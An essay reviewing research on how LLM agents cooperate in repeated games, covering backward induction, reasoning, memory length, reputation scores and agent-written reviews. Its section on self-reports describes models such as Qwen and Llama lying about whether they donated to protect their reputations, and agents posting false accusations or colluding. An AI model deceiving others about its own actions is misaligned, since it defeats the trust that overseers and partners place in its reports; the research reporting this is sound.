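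LLMs mostly don't take even the first step of backward induction, which is to defect in the last round. That step doesn't require predicting what the partner will do. When Pal and colleagues told five models that a match would last exactly ten rounds, four cooperated in every round of every game. The fifth, GPT-5, defected only in the last round.

GPT-5's behaviour amounts to a threshold strategy that starts defecting in round 10, the last round. Against a model that cooperates throughout, it earns 32 points and the other model earns 27. Two copies of GPT-5 earn 28 each, but a copy that expected the other to defect in round 10 could earn 30 by starting in round 9. People learn to make this adjustment with experience. The models had no earlier matches to learn from, so it would be fairer to compare them with people playing their first match.

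### One-round arithmetic in a 30-round game

SODE's prompt also states the exact number of rounds, 30 in the partner test. Jung and colleagues looked at what Qwen3-8B wrote before choosing and found that it frequently worked out the payoff of a single round. In one example from round 3, it lets p be the probability that the co-player cooperates and compares

cooperating: E[C] = 3p

defecting: E[D] = 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1

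The expected payoff is 4p + 1 for defecting and 3p for cooperating. Since the first is larger for any p, the agent defects. In round 14, it estimates from the record that p is about 0.5, calculates an expected 3 points for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating, and defects again.

The algebra is correct, and for a single round so is the conclusion. The mistake is to treat p as a fixed property of the partner, when the partner's later choices may depend on what Qwen does now. Against tit-for-tat, 30 rounds of cooperation earn 90 points and 30 rounds of defection earn 5 + 29 = 34. (The best plan, cooperating until the last round and then defecting, earns 92.)

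A better calculation would include the move's effect on the next round. By the formulas above, defecting gains 1 + p points now, or at most 2. In the next round, a partner who cooperates instead of defecting adds 3 points to the agent's score if the agent cooperates, and 4 if it defects. So the agent needs to estimate how much its current move will change the partner's next one. If the partner moves at random, the agent's move has no effect on the partner's, and Qwen's shortcut gives the right result.

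Because the ending is known, two players who reason perfectly, and know this about each other, would also defect in round 3, so Qwen's moves alone don't distinguish one-round arithmetic from backward induction. Its written reasoning shows one-round arithmetic, because the examples don't mention the last round or how defecting there would affect earlier rounds. Qwen also had little reason to be so pessimistic about its partner. In the simple comparison above, defecting from the start is right only for a player who is more than 98 percent sure that the partner won't reciprocate.

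### A reminder to consider the whole game

Jung and colleagues then added a sentence pointing out that the strategy with the best immediate payoff may not give the highest total over the game. They left the rules and payoffs unchanged and tried the sentence on Qwen and Llama. Their summary table, however, sets each model's result with the reminder beside the average for its whole group without it:

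| Comparison | Δ_reg before | Δ_reg after | ρ_drop before | ρ_drop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen against itself | +0.53 | +0.80 | +0.93 | +0.91 |
| "Reasoning" row of the summary | +0.29 | +0.80 | +0.49 | +0.91 |
| Llama against itself | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| "Instruction-tuned" row of the summary | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.18 |

The mismatch inflates Qwen's gain on Δ_reg and makes its tiny loss on ρ_drop look like a large gain. It also makes Llama seem to get worse, although both of its scores moved slightly towards zero.

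Qwen's real gain of 0.27 is still substantial, and it came from cooperation with generous partners. With the reminder, Qwen kept cooperating with them, while its cooperation with extortioners collapsed as before. If the reminder had merely made Qwen more agreeable, cooperation with both should have risen. The result supports Jung and colleagues' view that Qwen can reciprocate but often uses too short a time horizon. It doesn't show that Qwen started to maximize its total score, because steady cooperation would have scored higher against the extortioners too.

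The evidence comes from one reasoning model and one wording of the added sentence, with no neutral sentence for comparison. In their conclusion, Jung and colleagues describe the added sentence as a reminder that present actions affect future reputations, but it doesn't mention reputation.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Qwen's arithmetic fits a broader claim that models become more selfish when they reason. Li and Shirado (2025) present the best-known evidence in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. They compared two models from each of four companies, one with explicit reasoning and one without, and asked each model 100 times for a move in several games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who receives double. In their public goods game, four players can each contribute 100 points to a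 pot, which is doubled and divided equally among them.

| Models (without / with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperative answers | Public goods game: cooperative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning version cooperates less in every pair, but the size of the drop varies greatly. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperates even without reasoning, while Claude nearly always cooperates even with reasoning on. The Claude pair gives the cleanest comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched on or off, whereas o1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training.

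Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason step by step in the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with 15 steps. When they asked it to reflect on its first answer and respond again, the rate fell by 58 percent. Both experiments kept the model constant, but the instructions may have influenced the answers in other ways. For example, a request to answer again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. In one example of step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o itself wrote "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest" as its fifth step.

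A more basic objection is that these are single decisions. Each 100 points contributed returns only 50 to the contributor, so a model that cares about its own points should keep them. The prompt describes future interaction as "uncertain" and gives no goal, so either choice could be reasonable. A drop in cooperation may mean that the model has understood the payoffs better, and it is weak evidence of whether the model would cooperate when doing so earns it more points.

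Li and Shirado's repeated version is better evidence on that point. Groups of four agents played ten rounds without knowing the number in advance. With these payoffs, contributing can be an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3, if everyone stops contributing after the first defection. A group that always contributes gains 4,000 points over one that never does. GPT-4o groups contributed almost all the time and earned 3,932 points on average, while o1 groups contributed about 20 percent of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, the o1 agents contributed more over time and the GPT-4o agents less, and overall cooperation settled below 50 percent. The o1 agents in these mixed groups earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but far less than GPT-4o agents earned in groups of their own.

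A second study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute, and the game multiplied the contributions by 1.6. Agents could also choose between a group where they could enforce cooperation with rewards and punishments and one where they could not. In the first group, an agent could spend one token to reward another agent with one token or to punish it by taking away three.

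| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributing 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Traditional | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Traditional | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Traditional | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
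| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every traditional model contributes more than every reasoning model, which seems to support the paper's title. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested only o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, and its contributions rise with more reasoning. Contributions vary widely at high effort, so the trend is only suggestive, but it isn't evidence that more reasoning reduces contributions. All the reasoning models come from OpenAI, so the gap between the two types could partly reflect how that company trained its models.

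In the o3-mini rows, contributions and payoffs also move in opposite directions. At high effort, the agents earned 37.0 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed. At their level of contribution, they should have earned about 47.5. Punishment probably explains the shortfall, since each token an agent spends on it removes four from the group's total.

Later results weaken the claim further. In CoopEval, recent models mostly defected in single-round games with or without reasoning, and turning reasoning off hardly changed one Gemini model's scores in repeated games. GPT-5, a reasoning model, switched from always defecting to always cooperating when Pal and colleagues told it in the prompt that there would be more rounds. Overall, reasoning seems to make a model's choices follow its calculation of payoffs more closely. Whether that makes the model more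 or less cooperative depends on whether the calculation includes payoffs from later rounds.

### Longer memories

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that agents that remember more of a game are often worse at recognising a reliable partner. They had copies of seven open-weight models play one another for up to 500 rounds, showing them between 0 and 80 past rounds. The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name an amount and the one who names less gets a bonus. The prompt asked the models to maximize their long-run total and gave a 99 percent chance of another round, far above the 50 percent needed to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

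Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed". A selection of their cooperation rates, with reasoning, shows how much the results differ:

| Game | Model | 2 past rounds | 10 past rounds | 80 past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Five of the seven models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mistral-7B | 97% | 96% | 85% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 23% | 21% |
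| Public goods game | GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Public goods game | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust game | Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Trust game | Mistral-7B | 38% | 39% | 35% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the curse mostly affects GPT-OSS-20B. It affects more models in the other games, but the declines given that label range from 3 to 85 percentage points when agents see 80 past rounds instead of 2.

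Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a single defection provokes retaliation, and a long record keeps both in the prompt for many rounds. To test whether prompt length alone was responsible, they kept 80 rounds in the trust game's prompt but replaced most of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the record's content matters, not just its length. In Pal and colleagues' study, Claude's answers were similarly less forgiving when the prompt contained two past rounds instead of one.

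Reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 past rounds, cooperation was lower with reasoning than without it in 17 of the 28 combinations, higher in 4 and the same in 7. Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with Llama 3.3, which cooperated in the trust game 100 percent of the time without reasoning and 7 percent with it. For each model, however, they chose the game with the largest drop. Some results go the other way. Gemma, for example, never contributed to the public good without reasoning but did so 53 percent of the time with it.

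They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to later rounds. All the examples came from the public goods game, but cooperation with 80 rounds of history rose to at least 96 percent in all four games. This suggests that the training taught something more general than a particular answer. However, 98 percent of the examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned to consider the future, or simply to cooperate. Games between two copies that always cooperate can't show which it learned, though a few matches against a player that always defects would help.

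### How a choice changes during reasoning

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) follows a model's decision sentence by sentence. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, a larger relative of the one in SODE, and ran 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed opponents. The prompt stated a 70 percent chance of another round and showed the last ten rounds. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they cut off the text and measured how likely the model was to name each type of opponent and to choose each move.

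| Opponent | Best move | Chance of best move before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defect | Defect | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | Defect | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally helps, except against tit-for-tat. The table also supports the interpretation that reasoning helps by shifting the model from leaning towards cooperation with everyone to leaning towards defection with everyone. This shift improves its score against the first three opponents, where defection is always right, and against grim trigger once it has defected. The model identifies the random opponent in only 26 percent of rounds and grim trigger in 21 percent, yet its moves against both are usually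 right. Reasoning does help it distinguish somewhat between opponents, since its final chance of defecting is 0.65 against tit-for-tat and 0.94 against a constant defector.

At δ = 0.7, a player who defects once against a cooperating tit-for-tat player and then returns to cooperation expects 9.9 points, compared with 10 for cooperating throughout. Staying in mutual defection loses many more points, but the model increasingly did so. Its average chance of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten.

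Part of the problem is that the model can't tell what kind of partner it has while it keeps defecting. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the record in the prompt is the same whether the partner plays tit-for-tat or always defects. The model would give up 1 point by cooperating once to find out. If the partner is playing tit-for-tat, returning to cooperation earns an expected 7 points, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect.

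The model also abandoned correct conclusions as it reasoned. In 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds where it ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had favoured the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one case, it dropped the correct answer after rereading an old defection of its own. It expressed less and less doubt as a game went on, whether or not it was right.

These measurements give some reason to take written reasoning like Qwen's seriously, since the text changes what the model is about to do. They also show that the text is incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues estimated which words a model's internal activity was leading towards. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in these estimates 605 tokens (word fragments) before the model wrote it. Words about exploitation often appeared in the estimates for rounds where the model never wrote them. A model that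 writes only about expected points may therefore also be reacting to signs of exploitation, which makes it harder to tell from the text alone why it defected.

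## Acting on reputation and protecting one's own

Indirect reciprocity depends on agents taking a stranger's record into account and behaving better when their own record is at stake. An agent can do either without the other, so each ability needs its own score.

People act on others' reputations and protect their own. In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (2000), Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski let participants give money to others who could never return the favour. Participants gave often, and they gave more to people who had been generous to others. Their own giving was also on record, so they may have given partly to improve their own reputations. Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck studied this motive in *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'* (2002), where groups alternated between a public goods game and rounds of giving. Contributions to the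 public good stayed high while participants expected more rounds of giving, and fell quickly when they didn't.

### SODE's test with strangers

Jung and colleagues test both abilities with a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The agent sees a stranger's public score, between −5 and +5, and a short list of the stranger's recent moves. Each cooperative move counts +1 and each defection −1, so a stranger who cooperated four times and defected once has a score of +3. In half of the trials, they tell the agent in the prompt that its choice is public, which means that future opponents will see it and that it will raise or lower the agent's own score by 1. In the other half, the choice is anonymous and leaves no record. The test has 1,000 of these trials, spread about evenly over the eleven scores, and 10 control trials without any score or history.

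The *reputation gradient* measures how much the agent uses the stranger's record:

G_rep = cooperation rate (scores +3 to +5) − cooperation rate (scores −5 to −3)

The *observability effect* measures how much the agent protects its own record:

E_Ω = cooperation rate (public) − cooperation rate (anonymous)

The next table shows what some simple rules would score.

| Rule | G_rep | E_Ω |
|---|---|---|
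| Always cooperate, or always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate with strangers at +3 or above | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate whenever the choice is public | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperate with strangers at +3 or above, and with everyone when the choice is public | 0.5 | 0.73 |

The last rule combines both abilities but can't get the top score for either. An agent that protects its record by cooperating with everyone in public no longer distinguishes between strangers there, which halves its G_rep. A moderate G_rep is therefore not necessarily a weakness, and calculating it separately for public and anonymous trials would be clearer.

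Jung and colleagues report these averages for their two groups of models:

| | Three reasoning models | Two instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| G_rep | 0.532 | 0.372 |
| E_Ω | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Cooperation rate in control trials | 0.600 | 0.200 |

Both groups clearly use the stranger's record, although defecting in a single round earns more whatever the stranger's score is.

The evidence that models protect their own record is weaker. If each model answered all 1,000 test trials, the standard error of E_Ω is at most about 0.02 for either group. The reasoning models' 0.116 is then well above zero, but the instruction-tuned models' 0.039 could be chance. At some scores, the instruction-tuned models cooperated more when the choice was anonymous. The small effects may also be partly due to the test, because the agent plays one round and the prompt doesn't explain what a good score would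 be worth later.

The reasoning models cooperated more as the stranger's score rose, except that when the choice was anonymous, they sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect +5 (five cooperative moves and no defections) than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues suspect that the models exploit highly trustworthy partners when doing so can't affect their own reputation. The payoffs make this plausible, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. But there are only about 45 anonymous trials for each score, so even with three models combined, a gap of up to 12 percentage points between neighbouring scores could be chance. The +4 and +5 records also differ in length, because five moves always add up to an odd number and so can't produce a +4.

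The control trials suggest that reasoning models cooperate with complete strangers three times as often as instruction-tuned models do, but there were only ten such trials. At ten answers per model, the rates correspond to 18 of 30 answers for the reasoning models and 4 of 20 for the instruction-tuned ones. All ten trials use the same prompt, so more answers from the same model would be weak evidence about other models of its type. A single reasoning model that always cooperated would account for more than half of its group's cooperation rate of 0.600. Jung and colleagues give no separate figures for the five models in this part of the test, so models within a group may differ as much here as in the partner test.

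### CoopEval: the same partner or a partner's record

SODE's strangers are invented, with as many good records as bad ones. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues let the models create the records by playing one another. They compared several arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for self-interested players, using four games. Two are familiar from the first section: the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the three-player public goods game. The other two work like this:

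- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that many points. If they differ, both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both earn 10 if the first invests and the second shares. If the second keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the second player 20. Without the investment, they get 6 and 2 with sharing, or 4 each without it.

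The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts used neutral names for the moves and instructed each model to maximize its own total points. The model gave a probability for each move, and the program drew a move using those probabilities. Across all arrangements, each model made 8,586 decisions.

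GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the one exception to the near-universal defection in single rounds. It cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

In the repeated versions, the continuation probability was 0.8 and the prompt showed the last three rounds. One version kept the same partners throughout. Another changed them every round, but showed each player what its new partners had done in their recent games. A third also showed the records of those partners' earlier partners, and so on. These extra records can help a player judge whether a past defection was a betrayal or a punishment, which some social norms treat differently.

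The table gives the results for each game on CoopEval's scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Game | Single round | Same partners | New partners with records | New partners with deeper records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
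| Average | 0.072 | 0.587 | 0.321 | 0.227 |

Changing partners lowered the score in every game, and the records had no effect in the traveler's dilemma. The average of 0.321 comes mostly from the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma.

The trust game score of 0.67 reflects how often players invested, but not whether their partners shared, because the two players together earn 20 points whenever the first one invests and 8 whenever it doesn't, whatever the second one does. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score equals the share of cooperative moves, with earlier rounds counting for more.

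Cooperating with new partners can be a good strategy in principle, despite the low scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection gains 1 point immediately. If the next three partners see it and defect in response, the defector loses 1 point in each of those rounds, or 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points after allowing for the chance that the game ends first. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium in all of these repeated versions if the future matters enough and the records go back far enough, and their settings meet these conditions. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the models still have to coordinate on the better one.

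The researchers also tested two arrangements that rely on commitment. In one, players could hand their move to a mediator, a published rule that plays for everyone who delegates to it. In the other, they could sign a contract that attached payments to particular moves. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Average scores were 0.695 with mediators and 0.801 with contracts, much higher than when the same models had to rely on reputation.

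### What the models did with the records

The models punished bad records severely, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time on partners who had defected in the previous round. But they didn't reward good records enough. Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

This doesn't establish that a good record is worse than none, because all players lack a history in the first round and have one afterwards, so the comparison is also between the first round and later ones. By the later rounds, many models had met defectors and may have become more cautious with everyone. A partner who cooperated in the last round may also have defected in the two before it. To find out whether a good record helps, the researchers would need to introduce newcomers in the middle of a game.

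Some groups had little chance of building good records. When partners changed in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all models except the two Gemini versions made the selfish choice in 50 to 100 percent of their opening moves. Gemini lost points by being more cooperative. With deeper records, its reasoning version averaged 0.947 points a round in the public goods game, less than the 1 point guaranteed to a player who never contributes. Qwen averaged 1.151 in the same arrangement, the most of any model. A high payoff in these games can therefore come from taking advantage of contributors, so it doesn't show that a model handles reputation well.

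Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the deeper records, or the way the prompt presents them, do more harm than good. The trust game supports this, since the score fell from 0.67 to 0.43. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't, once their tests with other settings are included:

| Rounds shown | Continuation probability | Score with records | Score with deeper records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
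| 3 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The deeper records did better in two of the five settings and about equally well in a third. The table shows more clearly that, with ordinary records, cooperation fell as the continuation probability rose, although a longer future makes a good reputation more valuable. With the deeper records, the models did best when they saw only two rounds, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that longer histories can reduce cooperation. With a fixed partner, neither setting made much difference.

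An LLM that graded the models' written reasons found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 percent of the decisions with changing partners. Reciprocity appeared occasionally as a reason when partners stayed the same, but not when they changed. The models apparently treated the records more as evidence of danger than as a reason to be kind to players who had been kind to others.

### Why SODE and CoopEval seem to disagree

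SODE suggests that models respond strongly to reputation, while CoopEval suggests that reputation supports little cooperation. Both can be true, because SODE measures the difference between two cooperation rates and CoopEval measures how well a whole group does.

Suppose every agent in a group cooperates 80 percent of the time with partners who cooperated in the last round, and 10 percent of the time with those who defected. The difference of 0.7 is larger than either group's G_rep in SODE. If x is the share of agents who cooperated in the last round, the share in the next round is

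0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.7x

A group that starts with 90 percent cooperation falls to 73 percent after one round and 61 percent after two, and eventually settles at one third. Each time an agent fails to cooperate with a good partner, it gets a bad record, and its next partner will probably defect on it. If agents cooperated with good partners 95 percent of the time instead of 80, the group would settle at two thirds. Whether reputation can sustain cooperation therefore depends heavily on how reliably agents cooperate with good partners, which G_rep does not measure separately.

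SODE avoids this decline because Jung and colleagues supply the records, so 3 of the 11 scores belong to strangers with good reputations however often the models defect. SODE also gives the agent a partner's reputation as a score, while CoopEval's agents must infer it from a list of moves and payoffs. In the deeper version, that list branches into lists about other players.

The instructions differ as well, and most of CoopEval's models are much larger than SODE's. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. A simple first test would be to add a public score to CoopEval's histories. CoopEval also has no anonymous version with changing partners, so we can't tell whether its agents cooperate more because others will see their moves.

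### What agents say about one another

Records in SODE and CoopEval are always accurate, but reviews and recommendations can be vague, biased or false. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied whether LLM agents can sustain cooperation when they learn about strangers only from what other agents choose to write.

Their main test is a donation game for nine copies of one model. In each round, a donor can pay 1 unit to give a recipient 5. The recipient then publishes a praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical message about the donor for all agents to read. Every agent is a donor four times. Each of the 36 possible pairs meets exactly once, so nobody can repay a donor directly. The prompt describes the agents as self-interested and far-sighted, and gives a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. This works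 like a 99% chance that the game continues after each round.

Without messages, only the recipient learns what the donor did, and the two never meet again. A self-interested donor should then keep its unit. With truthful messages, donors can refuse to help anyone who has defected. An agent that keeps cooperating alternates between paying 1 and receiving 5, and with discount factor δ its expected total from its next turn as donor is

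−1 + 5δ − δ² + 5δ³ − … = (5δ − 1)/(1 − δ²)

An agent that defects gets nothing from then on. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is at least the cost divided by the benefit, which is 0.2 here, so 0.99 is far above the threshold. If the agents know that the game ends after 36 rounds, they should defect throughout, with or without messages.

| Model | No messages | Messages | Messages, known end | Messages and self-reports |
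|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 73% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% |

The messages raised cooperation in every model, often from zero to nearly 100 percent. DeepSeek with thinking on gives unusually clear evidence that a model can protect its own record. Adding messages took it from never cooperating to always cooperating, even in the first round, before there were any messages to read. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the discount factor, it cooperated 80 percent of the time at 0.5 and never at 0.1, which is below the threshold. GPT-4o mini cooperated in every round at both values,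 so its cooperation depends little on the value of a reputation.

These effects are much larger than SODE's E_Ω. One likely reason is that a good reputation brings rewards later in the donation game, and the prompt tells the donor that a permanent public message will follow. The agents also meet only copies of themselves, whereas CoopEval mixes models that may respond differently to the same record.

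The main prompts also helped by explaining how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues tested the models without this explanation and concluded that it isn't critical. That holds for DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, which still cooperated at least 98 percent of the time. But Llama's cooperation rate fell from 94 to 58 percent and Kimi's from 73 to 46, while Gemini's rose from 60 to 91. Each figure comes from only five runs, and some models' results varied widely between runs.

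Zhu and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models respond more to incentives than chat models do. o4-mini and DeepSeek with thinking on fit this description well. But two of the four models they count as reasoning models, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, are instruction-tuned, judging by their names. In the one direct comparison, between DeepSeek's two modes, thinking made little difference to the main results.

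### Praise, criticism and lies

Agents mostly praised donors who cooperated. When a donor defected, models in the reasoning group usually criticised it, while those in the chat group mainly wrote neutral comments. The groups differed less in a second game, a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, where 42.6 percent of the reasoning group's messages about defectors and 38.2 percent of the chat group's had a negative tone.

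Some messages were false. A Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had defected. A Qwen agent condemned a donor that had cooperated and advised others not to help it. Zhu and colleagues regard such messages as part of a realistic test, and cooperation often continued despite them. But an agent that believes a false accusation will refuse to help an innocent partner, and may then get a bad reputation itself.

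To check whether agents use the messages, the researchers added an agent that always defected and never wrote anything. The others cooperated with it less and less as reports of its behaviour accumulated. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest majority still earned more on average than the colluders.

The wording of the messages seems to matter as well as the verdict. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, without telling agents what the numbers meant, cooperation dropped sharply. Even after the researchers explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative, some models still did worse than with full messages. A compact score like SODE's may therefore be easy to read but leave out information that helps agents agree on how to treat one another.

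In the version with self-reports, donors published their own account of what they had done alongside the recipient's message, so they could also protect their reputation by lying. DeepSeek with thinking on always cooperated and always told the truth, and o4-mini was honest 97 percent of the time. Qwen never cooperated, and only 36 percent of its reports were true. In one case, it reasoned that conflicting reports would leave others uncertain, so it could keep its unit and claim to have given it away. Llama cooperated 15 percent of the time and was honest 15 percent of the time, which is what would happen if it always claimed to have cooperated. A test that only measures whether agents care about their reputation would not show whether they cooperate or lie to maintain it.

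Zhu and colleagues also tried reviews in a small market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could save 1 unit by making a low-quality product, and buyers could choose a standard product for 1 unit or a customized one for 3. A customized product was a good deal only if the quality was high. With DeepSeek in thinking mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 percent and the share of customized purchases from 8 to 95 percent, and both sides earned more. With Kimi, the share of high-quality products also reached 99 percent, but customized purchases rose only from 15 to 38 percent. Kimi's buyers earned twice as much as they did without reviews, while its sellers, who had paid for the better quality, earned about a quarter less.

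## How LLMs judge the conduct of others

SODE's reputation scores depend only on how often a stranger cooperated or defected, not on whom the stranger was dealing with. An agent that refuses to help a known cheat therefore loses as much reputation as one that cheats an honest partner. Other scoring rules treat the two cases differently, which can determine whether reputation sustains cooperation. The rule LLMs apply therefore matters if people or agents rely on them to judge who is trustworthy.

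### Four norms and a hard case

The theory mostly uses the one-sided donation game, with cost c and benefit b. Everyone has a good or a bad reputation, and after each decision observers give the donor a new one. A social norm can then be written as a table. Four norms dominate the literature:

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
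|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose Ana, who has a good reputation, refuses to help Ben, who has a bad one. Under simple standing and stern judging, she stays good. Under shunning she becomes bad, as she would have if she had helped him. Under image scoring she becomes bad because only her action counts. Uchida and Sasaki (2013) point out in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* that the next donor then refuses Ana because she is bad, becomes bad for refusing her, and so on, although each of them did what the others would have done.

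Ana also loses money by refusing. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculate what a good reputation is worth when everyone else helps good recipients and refuses bad ones. Under these four norms it is worth exactly b. Players are equally often donor and recipient, so on average Ana will be a recipient once before her next decision as a donor replaces her reputation. With b = 5 and c = 1, her expected gain from each choice is:

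| Norm | Ana helps Ben | Ana refuses Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | −1 + 5 = 4 | 0 |
| Simple standing | −1 + 5 = 4 | 5 |
| Stern judging | −1 | 5 |
| Shunning | −1 | 0 |

Under image scoring, a self-interested donor helps Ben, and so does everyone else, so defectors can keep receiving help without giving any. Under the other three norms, a self-interested donor does better by refusing him. Stern judging gives the largest incentive to refuse, at 6 points, compared with 1 for simple standing and shunning.

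More elaborate norms also consider the donor's own reputation. That gives eight situations to judge, and Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all 4,096 combinations of such a norm with a rule for acting. They found eight that keep cooperation high and resist rare newcomers who behave differently, now known as the *leading eight*. The eight agree on five of the situations:

| Donor | Recipient | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
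|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Varies | Varies |

Three entries are open, each with two possible values, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Under all eight, cooperation between good people keeps them good, cheating a good person makes anyone bad, a good person may refuse to help a bad one, and a bad person can recover by helping a good one. Simple standing and stern judging are among the eight, while image scoring and shunning are excluded because they fail on Ana's case.

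People don't quite follow the theory here either. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, ran three experiments in Japan, each with 200 participants, who rated donors on a scale from 3 to 15. The median rating for refusing to help a bad recipient was 9, the midpoint, in all three experiments, while the rating for helping one was 11 or 12. The ratings for refusal clustered around the middle instead of splitting between high and low, so most participants seem to have withheld judgement.

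### Twenty-one models as judges

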